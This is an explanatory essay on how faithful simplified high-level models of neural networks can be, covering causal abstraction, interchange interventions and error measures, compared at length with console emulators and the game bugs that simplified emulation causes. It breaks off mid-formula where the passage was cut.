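# How Approximate Can a High-Level Abstraction of a Neural Network Be and Remain Faithful?

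## What does it mean for a simpler model to stand in for a network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, not from rules a programmer wrote. Someone with a copy of the network can look up every number and still have no idea why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability is the research field that tries to explain why. Its explanations are often simpler models, with a few named quantities and a few steps between them, that are meant to work the way the network does.

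A simpler model offered as an explanation of a network can match the network on most inputs and fail on others. Similarly, a console emulator that simplifies the hardware can run most games correctly and fail on a few. The problem is common enough in interpretability that Puyin, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, built a method for finding the inputs on which a proposed explanation holds and those on which it fails.

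We can ask how much failure is tolerable only if we have some account of success. The most developed account is causal abstraction, a theory that began in the general study of cause and effect. Interpretability researchers adopted it around 2020.

### The network and its simplified copy

A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. A neural network fits this description. Its variables are its inputs, its output, and its activations, which are the numbers its internal units (neurons) produce on a given input. The rule for each activation is the arithmetic that computes it from the layer before. The network, described by its activations and the functions that compute them, is the low-level model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and alter every activation with perfect precision,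 which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. But researchers still lack a description of the network in terms a person can use.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that receives three digits a, b and c and always returns their correct sum. One guess is that the network first computes S = a + b and then adds c. This guess is also a causal model, with five variables (the three digits, S and the answer), and it is the high-level model here.

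To test the guess, a researcher needs an alignment, which maps each high-level variable to a set of activations and gives a rule for reading the variable's value from them. This is trivial for the digits and the answer, but the researcher must also assume that a particular group of neurons holds the intermediate variable S, and that assumption could be wrong.

An alignment discards much of the network's detail. Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment breaks down into three operations: dropping the neurons outside the chosen groups, treating the neurons in each group as a single variable, and mapping many different patterns of activity in a group to a single value. For example, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 may well produce different activations in the group, yet both must map to S = 9. Merging them is legitimate only if the rest of the network responds to both patterns in the same way, and a trained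 network might not do so exactly.

### Moving a value from one run to another

An intervention sets an internal variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. Most values a researcher could write into the group of neurons would never occur when the network runs normally, and they have no meaning under the alignment. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by using activations the network produced on another input. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the group's activations, then runs it on a base input, overwrites the group with the recorded values, and lets the network finish.

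Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the high-level model, S is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. Replacing the 3 with the 9 while keeping c = 3 changes the answer from 6 to 12. We can calculate this directly because the high-level model is fully known. To test the network, we copy the group's activations from the source run into the base run and check whether the network's answer also becomes 12.

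If the output stays at 6, the group makes no difference on this pair of inputs, perhaps because the network keeps S somewhere else. An answer of 9 would suggest that the group carries a single digit, and 15 that it carries all three. These readings are easy because each source digit exceeds its base digit by exactly 3, but for the same reason an answer of 12 shows only that two digits' worth of information moved, not which two. If the group held b + c, the network would compute 1 + 11 and also return 12.

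*Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a Stanford AI Lab blog post on the same method, uses a better pair, with base (1, 3, 5) and source (4, 5, 6). The original answer is 9. Replacing a + b with its value from the source gives 14, while replacing b + c gives 12. With digits drawn at random, about one pair in fifteen gives the same answer either way, so a handful of pairs is normally enough to tell the two possibilities apart.

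A single match is therefore only evidence that the group holds S, while a match on every pair of inputs would establish it. A mismatch shows that either the high-level model or that alignment is wrong, but doesn't by itself show which. The network may still compute a + b, but in a different layer or across more neurons than the researcher examined.

### Why matching outputs is not enough

A second algorithm computes T = b + c first and then adds a. It gives the same sum as the first on all thousand possible inputs, because a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c, so no test set can distinguish them. They differ only in what happens when someone changes an intermediate value. Setting S to 9 makes the first algorithm output 9 + c, but the second has no S to set.

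*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) states the general principle that having a particular causal structure means satisfying a set of counterfactual statements about what interventions would do. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) likewise require the two levels to agree on hypothetical statements ("were such and such to happen, this would be the result") as well as factual ones.

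Knowing what a network computes on the way to its answer gives some basis for predicting what it will do on inputs that no one has tried. This matters little for a network that adds three digits, because a table of a thousand sums would predict it perfectly. But nobody can check that a simpler model and a realistic network agree on every input, and output tests are least informative about unfamiliar inputs, where Stanford AI Lab warns that behaviour may become unsystematic.

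High-level models that solve the same task can differ in how well they match a network's internal computation. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on a task with four objects, where the right answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. They then compared three high-level models that all solve the task perfectly. The first computes whether each pair matches, the second computes this only for the left pair, and the third stores only the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the final step. Under interchange interventions in the network's first layer, the best alignments they found for the first two models matched the network in 100% and 99% of cases. The best alignment for the third matched it in 52%,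 which is about chance.

The two high scores are compatible because a network can have more than one correct abstraction. The model that keeps only the left pair's result is a coarser version of the one that keeps both. The third model is wrong about that layer, and no amount of output testing would have shown the error.

Some popular explanation methods are designed to model only a network's outputs. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input. Two networks that behave identically get the same LIME explanation even if their internals differ. As Geiger and colleagues observe in their 2025 paper, a LIME explanation therefore carries no information about the causal steps between input and output.

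### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard vocabulary. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. For example, a developer can train a separate text generator on human-written explanations, attach it to a classifier, and get fluent reasons for every decision with no guarantee that they have anything to do with the classifier.

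Someone who explained a language model's addition by the schoolbook method of columns and carrying could predict the right sums and still be wrong about the mechanism. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark reverse engineered three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, a shape that winds round as the number grows. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, somewhat as one turns the hand of a clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a similar module in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that uses circular representations of numbers for problems such as finding the month six months after August.

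Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on its faithfulness. That seems right, since an implausible explanation at least puts its reader on guard. But faithfulness has no direct measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models. Causal abstraction is one of these criteria, though it has the advantage that it can be stated exactly.

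### The exact condition

Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the network and $\mathcal{H}$ for the high-level model. Let $i$ be an intervention on the network (choosing the input counts as part of it), and let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the network with that intervention in place. $\mathrm{Run}$ carries out the computation and returns the values of all the variables. The alignment supplies two translations: $\tau$ turns a state of the network into a state of the high-level model, and $\omega$ turns an intervention on the network into one on the high-level model. Then $\mathcal{H}$ is an exact abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every intervention $i$ that the alignment can translate,

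$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

The equation compares two routes from an intervention on the network to a high-level result. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and runs only the high-level model. The equation requires both routes to always give the same result, which mathematicians express by saying that the diagram of the two routes commutes. In the adder, the left route copies the activations from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) and reads 12 off the output neurons. The right route sets S to 9 and computes 9 + 3 = 12. The equation covers every high-level variable, whereas the tests above compared only the final answer.

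If the condition holds, anyone can use the five-variable model to work out what a change to S would do, without running the network, and be certain that the network would give the same result. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery (2026)* describes a further hope that researchers who know the high-level computation could steer the network by translating a desired change in a high-level variable into a change to particular neurons.

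The condition goes back to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which was not specifically about neural networks. Its main example was a gas. A litre of it contains some 10²² particles, yet people reason about heating it in terms of temperature and pressure. Rubenstein and colleagues wanted to know when it is safe to switch from the detailed description to the simpler one, and they called a safe switch an exact transformation.

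They also gave an example of an unsafe merger. Medical researchers used to treat total cholesterol as a single cause of heart disease and got contradictory results: raising it increased the risk in some trials and lowered it in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which affect the risk in opposite directions. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects, so no consistent causal model has the total as its variable. S = a + b is a merger of the same form. It works as a variable only if the rest of the network depends on nothing about a and b except their sum.

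Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found the 2017 definition too loose because it put almost no limits on how interventions in one model are translated into interventions in the other. A convenient translation can therefore hide real differences between the models. They describe two models, each with two binary variables. In one model the second variable copies the first, and in the other the two are independent. If the only permitted interventions set the first variable in the copying model, and set both variables to the same value in the independent model, then each model counts as an exact transformation of the other, even though only the copying model contains a causal link.

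They solved this by having the translation of states determine the translation of interventions. They then tightened the definition in steps, ending with constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable corresponds to a separate cluster of low-level variables. The adder example uses this form. In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks and tested it experimentally with interchange interventions. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to quantities that several overlapping sets of neurons carry jointly, which separate clusters cannot capture.

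### When no group of neurons holds the variable

That extension addressed a practical problem, which the 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues illustrates with a two-neuron network that computes logical AND. The network outputs "true" when its final number is above zero, and it is right on all four inputs. The obvious alignment pairs the first neuron with the first input's truth value. To test it, the first neuron's activation is copied from a run on the source input (true, true) into a run on the base input (false, true). The matching swap in the high-level model makes both values true, so its answer becomes "true", but the network's final number is about −0.26, which means "false". The single-neuron alignment fails because the network's weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees before adding them up, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees and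 swapping the first coordinate there makes every test succeed.

Distributed alignment search, the method that paper introduces, learns such a rotation. It multiplies a layer's activations by a rotation matrix, replaces some of the resulting coordinates with those from the source run, reverses the rotation, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts only the matrix, leaving the network and the high-level model frozen, to bring the network's answers as close as possible to the ones the high-level model predicts. On the four-object task, this method reached 100%, while an exhaustive search over groups of individual neurons in the same layer reached at most 60%.

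### Why exact abstraction is rare

Exact abstractions exist. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for the four-object task, with three possible shapes for each object and 81 possible inputs. In a computer check, the network matched the simpler model on every interchange intervention, including all 531,441 combinations of one base and two sources. Training can also push a network towards a chosen structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* proposes adding interchange interventions to the training data and penalising wrong answers on them.

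Ordinary training includes no such pressure. It rewards correct outputs, whether or not the network computes them in a way a person would write down. Activations are also continuous, whereas the variables in an explanation usually take a few distinct values. A group of neurons that encodes S = 9 may keep a faint trace of whether the 9 came from 4 + 5 or from 3 + 6. Even if that trace almost never affects the answer, it could change it in a close case. A network trained on messy data may also process different kinds of input in different ways, so a high-level model with only one method would fit only some of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues say that perfect abstraction is unlikely in networks trained on complex real-world tasks.

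The definition allows for none of this. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it is a hard equivalence, which either holds or does not. Even the three-digit adder has a million pairs of base and source inputs, and a high-level model that matched it on all but one of them would fail the condition, just as a model that matched on none would. In practice, researchers report a graded score instead, most often the share of interchange interventions on which the two models give the same output.

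## Which games break under simplified emulation, and why?

Two explanations can each match a network on 99% of tests and still fail in very different ways on the other 1%. Emulator developers have long dealt with similar failures. An emulator is a program that lets one machine run software written for another, and most emulators of old game consoles leave out some of what the console does. When this makes a game crash, players complain, and developers have sometimes spent years looking for the cause.

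### Three levels of detail

A console contains several chips that work at the same time, usually a main processor, a graphics chip and a sound chip, with a clock to keep them in step. The processor in Nintendo's Game Boy Advance (GBA) runs at about 16 million clock cycles a second. The developer endrift, who created the GBA emulator mGBA, has written a guide to the different ways to imitate a console.

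Low-level emulation (LLE) carries out the same operations as the original chip. If the chip runs a program, the emulator runs the same program, one instruction at a time. Cycle-accurate emulation also reproduces the timing, so every operation happens on the correct clock cycle relative to the rest of the console. In high-level emulation (HLE), the developer works out what the chip accomplishes and writes a new routine that has the same visible effect without reproducing the chip's own steps.

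Timing matters because the chips affect each other. Suppose an operation takes the processor two cycles, while the graphics chip draws one pixel every cycle. A cycle-accurate emulator does half the operation, draws a pixel, does the other half and draws the next pixel. A simpler emulator finishes the operation and then draws both pixels. It still counts two cycles, so the chips stay in step overall. But if the second half of the operation changes the first pixel's colour, the simpler emulator draws that pixel in the new colour, while the console would already have drawn it in the old one. Constantly switching between chips makes an emulator slow, so mGBA emulates the GBA in the simpler way, which endrift calls cycle-count accuracy.

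High-level emulation (HLE) fails when the replacement routine behaves differently from the original component. Low-level emulation (LLE) can perform all the right operations and still fail, because it performs them at the wrong time or gets a rare case wrong. A high-level model of a neural network is closer to HLE, since it also replaces a mechanism with a description of what it does. However, most of the famous examples of broken games involve low-level emulators.

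### Replacing a chip by what it does

The best record of HLE proper comes from the Nintendo 64, a 1996 console with two coprocessors besides its main processor. One of them, the RSP, runs a program that each game loads into it, which developers call microcode. A commenter on OSnews' *The masterpiece graphic microcode behind the Nintendo 64 version of Indiana Jones* explains that microcode is ordinary code. It reads a stream of commands from the game, does the geometry and lighting, and passes drawing commands to the other coprocessor, the RDP.

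Szablewski (2026) recounts in *How to Make a Nintendo 64 Game in 2026* that only Nintendo's own software library could use the RSP in the console's first years. Most games therefore sent it commands in a few standard formats. This let emulator developers skip the microcode, read the commands, and have a PC's graphics card draw the same triangles. Szablewski describes this as emulating the intent to draw a triangle. UltraHLE (1999) used the method while the console was still on sale, and it was very fast. But Near (also known as byuu), who developed the Super Nintendo emulator bsnes, writes in *State of Emulation II* (2007) that UltraHLE's only official release ran just two games, and even those needed countless special fixes.

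Later emulators leave the graphics to a separate module called a plugin, which has to identify the microcode a game is using. According to a post in Hack64's *Fast3D Microcodes*, the game gives the RSP a task record that points to the microcode and its data. The plugin can compute a checksum of that microcode and look it up in a table of microcodes its developers have already worked out. If it finds a match, it uses the replacement routines for that microcode. If it doesn't, it can't reliably read the commands, because the same number can mean different things in different microcodes.

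Factor 5, a studio that made Star Wars games, wanted more from the console than Nintendo's microcode offered. In Time Extension's *Factor 5's Julian Eggebrecht On Star Wars, Indiana Jones And Choosing N64*, the studio's co-founder recalls that developers were not allowed direct access to the RSP, because Nintendo and its hardware partner thought no outside team could handle the complexity. Factor 5 asked for access and got it. The studio wrote its own microcode to generate landscapes, draw more polygons and light scenes in real time, and used it in Rogue Squadron, Indiana Jones and the Infernal Machine, and Battle for Naboo. Because these games used custom microcode, emulators' existing replacement routines did not work for them.

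Someone had to decode each microcode from its machine code. The developers of GLideN64, an HLE plugin, spent several months and wrote about 1,300 lines of code to support Rogue Squadron, far more than for any earlier microcode. GLideN64 (2018) describes the work on the other two games, which lasted from December 2017 to May 2018. One developer, olivieryuyu, deciphered the microcode and explained it in spreadsheets. His partner wrote the replacement, about 2,300 lines, and admits that he often wanted to give up. Their earlier work helped only partly, because the landscape code in Battle for Naboo has almost nothing in common with that in Rogue Squadron, although the same studio wrote both.

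World Driver Championship and Stunt Racer, from the studio BOSS, were hard to emulate for a different reason. GLideN64's *HLE implementation of BOSS ZSort microcode* (2019) explains that their microcode handles both graphics and sound in fewer than 1,024 instructions, which no other known microcode does. Emulators kept graphics and sound in separate plugins. To reproduce this microcode, the graphics plugin had to change a register that plugins were not allowed to change, so the developers of one emulator changed the emulator itself. Improving either plugin would not have fixed the problem, because it came from how emulators divided the console into parts.

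GLideN64 (2019) found that Rare's GoldenEye 007 and Perfect Dark bypass the RSP by sending their sky and water polygons directly to the RDP as raw drawing data. A plugin that reads only the RSP's commands misses these polygons, so both games need some low-level emulation even in HLE mode.

Even a single arithmetic function can be hard to replace. The GBA has a built-in routine that calculates arctangents, with slightly odd results. According to a bug list on the mGBA forum, Shining Soul II can freeze if an emulator's replacement doesn't reproduce those results, even if the replacement is more accurate.

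According to GLideN64, HLE usually has fewer glitches than LLE and runs faster. But it depends on someone having understood the game's particular microcode, so success with one game is weak evidence about a game that uses different microcode.

### Details that games turned out to need

Low-level emulators run the game's own code, so they can't misread its commands in this way. They fail when a game depends on a hardware detail that the emulator's developers left out or didn't know about.

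Mega Man Battle Network 4: Blue Moon, for the GBA, used to crash in emulators during one stage because it reads from memory addresses that don't exist. The GBA doesn't block such reads. When no memory chip responds, its processor picks up whatever value was last on the bus, the shared wires that carry data. That value is normally an upcoming instruction that the processor has fetched in advance, so emulators returned that. In April 2015 Martin Korth, who wrote the emulator NO$GBA, announced an exception, which mGBA explains in an article on emulation puzzles. When the processor uses its compact instruction format and runs code from a small memory on its own chip, the fetch leaves a different value on the bus. Nintendo had missed this too, and the game also crashes on the original Nintendo DS, which could play GBA games, but not on the later DS Lite.

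An emulator can also break a game by supplying memory that the cartridge lacks. Battletoads & Double Dragon reads from addresses where its cartridge has no memory, and it works because of the values left on the bus. According to NESdev Wiki's *Tricky-to-emulate games*, if an emulator supplies real memory there, the game can crash at the end of the first stage, when the character Abobo appears. Filling that memory with the value 255 reliably causes the crash, and filling it with zeroes reliably avoids it.

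Altered Space, for the original Game Boy, depends on a hardware fault. The graphics chip can interrupt the processor when it reaches certain stages of drawing. All these stages share one signal line, and the processor responds only when the line goes from 0 to 1. If one stage begins at the moment another ends, the line stays at 1 and the second interrupt never arrives. An emulator that delivers both interrupts, as the designers presumably intended, corrupts the game's graphics.

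In the SNES game Air Strike Patrol, the player's aircraft casts a shadow on the ground, which players use to aim their bombs. The game draws the shadow by changing display settings while the console is partway through drawing a line of the picture. According to Near, every SNES emulator in 2007 still drew each line all at once, so none could correctly show a change made partway through a line. The game runs without the shadow, and Near remarked in a 2011 article, quoted on NeoGAF, that the omission is easy to overlook if you don't know the shadow should be there.

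| Cause | What the emulator gets wrong | Games affected |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The right events happen at the wrong moment | Air Strike Patrol, Battletoads, Madden NFL 06 and 07 |
| Undefined behaviour | An operation outside the documentation gives a different result | Mega Man Battle Network 4, Battletoads & Double Dragon |
| Hardware bugs | The emulated chip works as its designers intended | Altered Space, Legend of Zerd |
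| Code beneath the assumed interface | The game bypasses or replaces the standard commands | Rogue Squadron, GoldenEye 007 |

Undefined behaviour and timing can combine to break a game. Hello Kitty Collection: Miracle Fashion Maker would not start in any GBA emulator, because it loops until it reads a certain value from an address that doesn't exist. If that read always returns the instruction the processor has just fetched, the value never changes and the loop never ends. The explanation came in January 2020 from a Pokémon Emerald glitch that worked only on a real console (mGBA, 2020). In emulators, the glitch hung in a similar loop, and endrift noticed that music was playing. The GBA plays music by direct memory access (DMA), in which separate hardware copies data without the processor. If a DMA transfer falls between the processor's fetch and its read, the read returns the value the transfer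 left on the bus.

### The puzzles that were open in 2017

Two of the hardest GBA bugs that endrift wrote about in 2017 had no known explanation at the time, and both turned out to be timing problems. In one, the game Lady Sia showed a stray bar of ocean spray in the middle of the screen. The game switches on a background layer while the console is drawing the picture. A hardware test eventually showed that the layer takes three lines to appear, but emulators displayed it immediately.

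In the emulator mGBA, Madden NFL 06 and 07 smeared the whole background during the coin toss. The bug report, *Madden NFL 06 and Madden NFL 07*, traced the smear to a DMA transfer that the game should already have switched off. The game sets a scaling value correctly, but the transfer then overwrites it with zero. mGBA (2021) fixed the problem by making the processor wait when it accesses video memory in one of the display modes. Hardly any other game would reveal that this short delay was missing.

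Progress on the SNES game Magical Drop was harder because its behaviour varies between consoles, so an emulator has no single correct output to imitate. The game sometimes freezes instead of showing the "game over" screen. According to another mGBA article, the leading hypothesis at the time was that the game fails to initialise the sound chip, whose starting state is partly random. When Near randomised that whole state in an emulator, another game began to lose sound effects, so only some of it can be random.

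### Patching the exceptions

When a game breaks, an emulator developer can either find out what the hardware does or write a rule that makes the game work. Near calls the second option a hack. Some hacks apply only when the emulator detects a particular game. Others apply to every game, but developers chose them to suit a few.

In 2007, Near's emulator contained hacks of the second type. Because it drew each line all at once, it had to read the display settings at a single moment. Near chose cycle 512, which happened to work for every game anyone had tested. Reading them two cycles earlier broke a game called Battle Blaze, and reading them four cycles later broke another. Cycle 512 didn't correspond to anything in the console, which draws throughout the line.

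A rule written for one game may fail on another. The baseball game Bottom of the 9th centres its title screen by starting to read each line of the stored picture partway along. GLideN64's main developer knew of no other game that did this and wrote special code for it. The European version of International Superstar Soccer 98 later turned out to do the same, but it also stops reading before the end of each line, so the special code shifted its picture off the screen.

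### When errors cancel, and when everyone makes the same one

In all these cases a more accurate emulator breaks fewer games, but the Game Boy game Pinball Fantasies was an exception. In 2017 crude emulators seemed to run it properly, while accurate ones crashed after a few seconds of play. endrift and Lior Halphon, who develops the emulator SameBoy, tried introducing deliberate errors, mostly in the handling of interrupts, and many different errors each seemed to fix the game.

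Halphon solved the problem a few months later, and endrift explains the solution in mGBA's *Holy Grail Bugs Revisited* (2018). The processor first detects that an interrupt is waiting, then checks which one it is so that it can jump to the right code. If the waiting interrupts change between these two steps, the processor jumps to the code for the new one, or to address 0 if none is left. This happens in Pinball Fantasies. The game also depends on the dropped interrupts that affect Altered Space, as GbdevWiki's *Tricky-to-emulate games* notes, and on accurate video timing.

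An emulator that gets all of this right can run the game, and apparently one whose errors happen to offset each other can too. An emulator with most but not all of its errors corrected can do worse than either. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve a model in small steps and judge each step by its results.

VisualBoyAdvance (VBA), an older GBA emulator, correctly ran a group of games that clear memory by starting a DMA transfer from an address that DMA can't read, usually address 0. VBA wrote zeroes for these transfers, which is what the games needed. But when endrift tried such transfers on a real console, they never produced zeroes. The console's four DMA channels share one register, and a transfer from an unreadable address repeats the last value that any channel left there. In the games, that value usually came from a stretch of silent audio, which consists of zeroes. VBA's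 rule therefore works only because of what the games happen to transfer beforehand, and a high-level model can match a network by the same kind of accident.

Hobbyists who modified old games sometimes tested their versions only in VBA, so these versions came to depend on VBA's errors and fail on a real console. In 2021, the emulator mGBA added a mode that deliberately copies those errors.

D.K. King of Swing shows why agreement among emulators is weak evidence of accuracy. The game crashed when the player entered one level in every GBA emulator that endrift tried, though an ancient version of VBA reportedly ran it. The game writes to one bit in a settings register and crashes if the bit changes, which never happens on the console. The standard documentation lists the bit as read-only, yet all the major emulators let the game change it, including the one by the documentation's author.

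### The dispute over "good enough"

For years most people played SNES games on ZSNES, which endrift calls wildly inaccurate. It ran the popular titles well, and its users had few complaints. Near started bsnes in 2004 because other developers cared only whether games ran, and most were willing to add game-specific hacks.

Slashdot's *A Quest For the Perfect SNES Emulator* quotes Near's estimate that an emulator could run on a 25 MHz processor in the 1990s, while an accurate one might need up to 3 GHz, or 120 times the clock speed. As an example of the errors that accuracy prevents, Near pointed out that ZSNES ran its emulated processor more than 40% too fast, so the triangles in the opening of a Zelda game finished spinning too early. Many readers were unmoved, and one replied that ZSNES was perfect and that he didn't care how many times the triangles spun. Another answered that the same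 kind of error makes a room in Sink or Swim fill with water so quickly that the player drowns at once.

Near's position had already softened by 2007. *State of Emulation II* describes diminishing returns, in which a small loss of speed at first greatly improves compatibility, but later improvements are tiny and require large losses of speed. Drawing the SNES picture pixel by pixel would mean coordinating two chips more than ten million times a second, compared with under sixteen thousand times when drawing line by line. On a typical PC of the time, switching between the chips would alone take over 1.2 seconds for each second of play. Near expected pixel-by-pixel drawing to fix no games but wanted to do it anyway, out of interest in the hardware.

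The trade-off is slightly less strict than that curve suggests. According to endrift, Near's emulator could have been much faster, but it was slow partly because Near kept the code readable as a form of documentation. And endrift set out to make mGBA faster and more accurate than VBA, which was possible because VBA was poorly optimised and many corrections didn't slow the emulator down.

Near eventually split the emulator in two. In Ars Technica's *How SNES emulators got a few pixels from complete perfection* (2020), Near describes higan as the version for absolute accuracy and hardware documentation, and bsnes as the one for performance and ease of use. That seems sensible, because a person replaying a childhood favourite and a person preserving a record of the hardware can reasonably have different standards for what is good enough. The original ZSNES developers returned in April 2026 with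 Super ZSNES, and Ars Technica (2026) reports that the attraction this time is graphics and sound that go beyond the original.

### Why nobody can certify an emulator

On 4 August 2007, Near got all of the roughly 3,000 known commercial SNES games running with no known bugs. Two people from outside the project had tested every game. Near still argued that perfect emulation is impossible, because the hardware itself doesn't always give the same output for the same input, and components and clocks vary from one console to the next. Near also argued that nobody could verify perfect emulation, because a thousand people could play through every game without triggering a certain event, and an error might affect something that no existing game uses.

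Near's emulator soon provided an example. In the SNES game Speedy Gonzales: Los Gatos Bandidos, pressing a button in level 6-1 froze the game in every SNES emulator until 2010. The cause resembled that of the Hello Kitty bug. The game keeps reading an address that doesn't exist until the value changes, which happens only if a DMA transfer occurs at the right instant within an instruction. The freeze was already present when Near announced that there were no known bugs. The game doesn't save progress, so a tester had to play every earlier level in one sitting to find the freeze.

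Other failures depend on what the player did earlier. GbdevWiki describes one in Wario Land 3. If an emulator lets the game write to video memory at times when the console would block it, the player can get stuck on a vine in the level Pool of Rain. This doesn't happen if Pool of Rain is the first level played after switching on, so a tester who went straight there would miss the bug.

Developers try to reach such cases with test programs, which put the hardware into a chosen state and record what happens. They compare the results from a console with those from the emulator. A test can isolate behaviour that no known game depends on. In 2017, the two Game Boy emulators that endrift considered by far the most accurate both failed tests of how moving objects on the screen affect the timing of the graphics chip. The tests can also be wrong. Alyosha, who develops the emulator GBAHawk, ran a new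 set of GBA tests and fixed most of the failures, but left one because a real console also fails that test.

Compatibility lists record the results game by game. The entry *Madden NFL 07* (xemu, 2025) rates the Xbox version of the game playable with minor issues. It gives the date of the test, the exact version of the emulator, and the tester's processor, graphics card and operating system. The rating applies only to that game under those conditions.

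By these standards, SNES emulation is nearly complete. Near reported in 2020 that every officially licensed title was fully playable, except those that need unusual accessories such as an exercise bike. The exact timing of the video chips remained unfinished. Nintendo 64 emulation has improved greatly since UltraHLE, and Szablewski reports that the emulator ares now reproduces both coprocessors in full, including RSP timing. But no emulator yet reproduces the console's slow memory accurately, so Szablewski, who released a new Nintendo 64 game in 2026, could test its effects only on a real console.

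### How far the comparison goes

In this analogy, the console stands for the neural network, the emulator for the high-level model, and the games for the inputs. Results about consoles do not prove anything about networks, but they suggest what to look for. The analogy suggests that the few inputs on which a simplification fails share a dependence on some detail it dropped, rather than being a random sample. A researcher who can identify that detail may be able to predict which other inputs will fail.

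The biggest difference between a console and a trained network is that engineers designed the console and its interfaces. Nintendo created the Nintendo 64's command stream for game studios to use, and HLE developers could build on that boundary even before they understood what lay behind it. They could learn what most commands were for from the documentation, even where it contained mistakes. (Researchers have also used designed hardware, the 6502 processor, to test methods of explanation.) Nobody designed or documented the internal boundaries of a trained network, so the researcher has to guess at an alignment. Because training rewards only correct outputs, a network may resemble the work of Factor 5 or Rare more than that of a studio that kept to the standard commands.

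Networks are easier to inspect, however, because a researcher can read their values directly. To find out what value the GBA was reading in the Pokémon loop, endrift had to change the game so that it displayed the value as a screen colour. An exact copy of the network is also a better reference than a console, because consoles age and their components vary.

Near's doubt about verification is more serious for a network. The SNES has about 3,000 games, and people could at least start all of them. A language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could list, and each can serve as the base or the source of an interchange intervention. A failed explanation is also harder to notice than a frozen or smeared screen, because the network keeps producing its answers. The error is more like the missing shadow in Air Strike Patrol, which people noticed only if they knew what the original looked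 like.

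## How is the error of an abstraction measured?

Emulators lost the shadow in Air Strike Patrol because they treated every moment within a line of the picture as the same, and high-level models of neural networks go wrong in a similar way. An alignment gives many different patterns of activity the same high-level value, and errors appear when those patterns have different effects later in the network. To measure the error, we have to decide how large each of these mistakes is and how to combine them all into one number, and the second choice matters more.

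### When merged states behave differently

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, state exactly when it is safe to merge low-level states. They call their requirement the abstract invariance condition. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be two states of the low-level model, and let $C$ be any cluster of low-level variables that stands for one high-level variable. The function $f_C$ computes the values in that cluster, $\tau_C$ translates them into a high-level value, and $u$ stands for outside influences that the model doesn't explain. The condition is that

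$$\tau(v_1)=\tau(v_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau_C\big(f_C(v_1,u)\big)=\tau_C\big(f_C(v_2,u)\big)$$

for every cluster $C$ and every $u$. In words, if two states have the same high-level description, then whatever the low-level model computes from them must also have the same high-level description. In the three-digit adder, replacing the activations for 4 + 5 with those for 3 + 6 must leave the answer unchanged.

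Total cholesterol fails this test, as a simplified numerical example from Xia and Bareinboim shows. In their model, HDL and LDL are each either high or low. Someone with high LDL and low HDL has a 90% chance of heart disease, and everyone else has a 10% chance. A person with only high LDL and a person with only high HDL have the same total cholesterol, so a model that uses total cholesterol as its variable has to give them the same risk, which can't be right for both because their actual risks are 90% and 10%.

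Using the difference, LDL minus HDL, fixes this. It also merges two states, one where both are high and one where both are low, but the risk is 10% in each, so merging them loses no information relevant to heart disease. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, in general, a high-level model that answers every causal question correctly exists exactly when the low-level model, or another that gives the same answers to all such questions, satisfies the condition.

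A high-level model can also contain a wrong rule. If an explanation of the adder gave the last step as S + 2c, a researcher could correct the rule and keep the same variables. An error that comes from merging is harder to remove, because no rule written in terms of total cholesterol can recover the difference that is lost in the total.

### From single errors to one number

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, extended the exact theory to models that contain such errors. Their running example is El Niño, a warming of the equatorial Pacific. Earlier researchers had compressed detailed maps of wind and sea temperature into a model with one variable for wind and one for temperature. Its predictions of how a change in the wind would affect the sea were useful but only roughly right. Beckers and colleagues wanted to define how inaccurate such a model is.

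They start with a distance $d$ between two states of the high-level model. In the adder it could be the difference between two answers, so that 13 is at distance 1 from 12. Then they compare the two routes that the exact definition requires to agree. It helps here to separate the input $x$ from the change $j$ that a researcher makes inside the network. The error in a single case is

$$e(x,j)=d\Big(\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_{x,j})\big),\ \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(x,j)}\big)\Big).$$

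Inside the brackets, the network's translated result comes first and the high-level model's prediction second. The high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error at most $\alpha$ if

$$\max_{x,j}\ e(x,j)\le\alpha,$$

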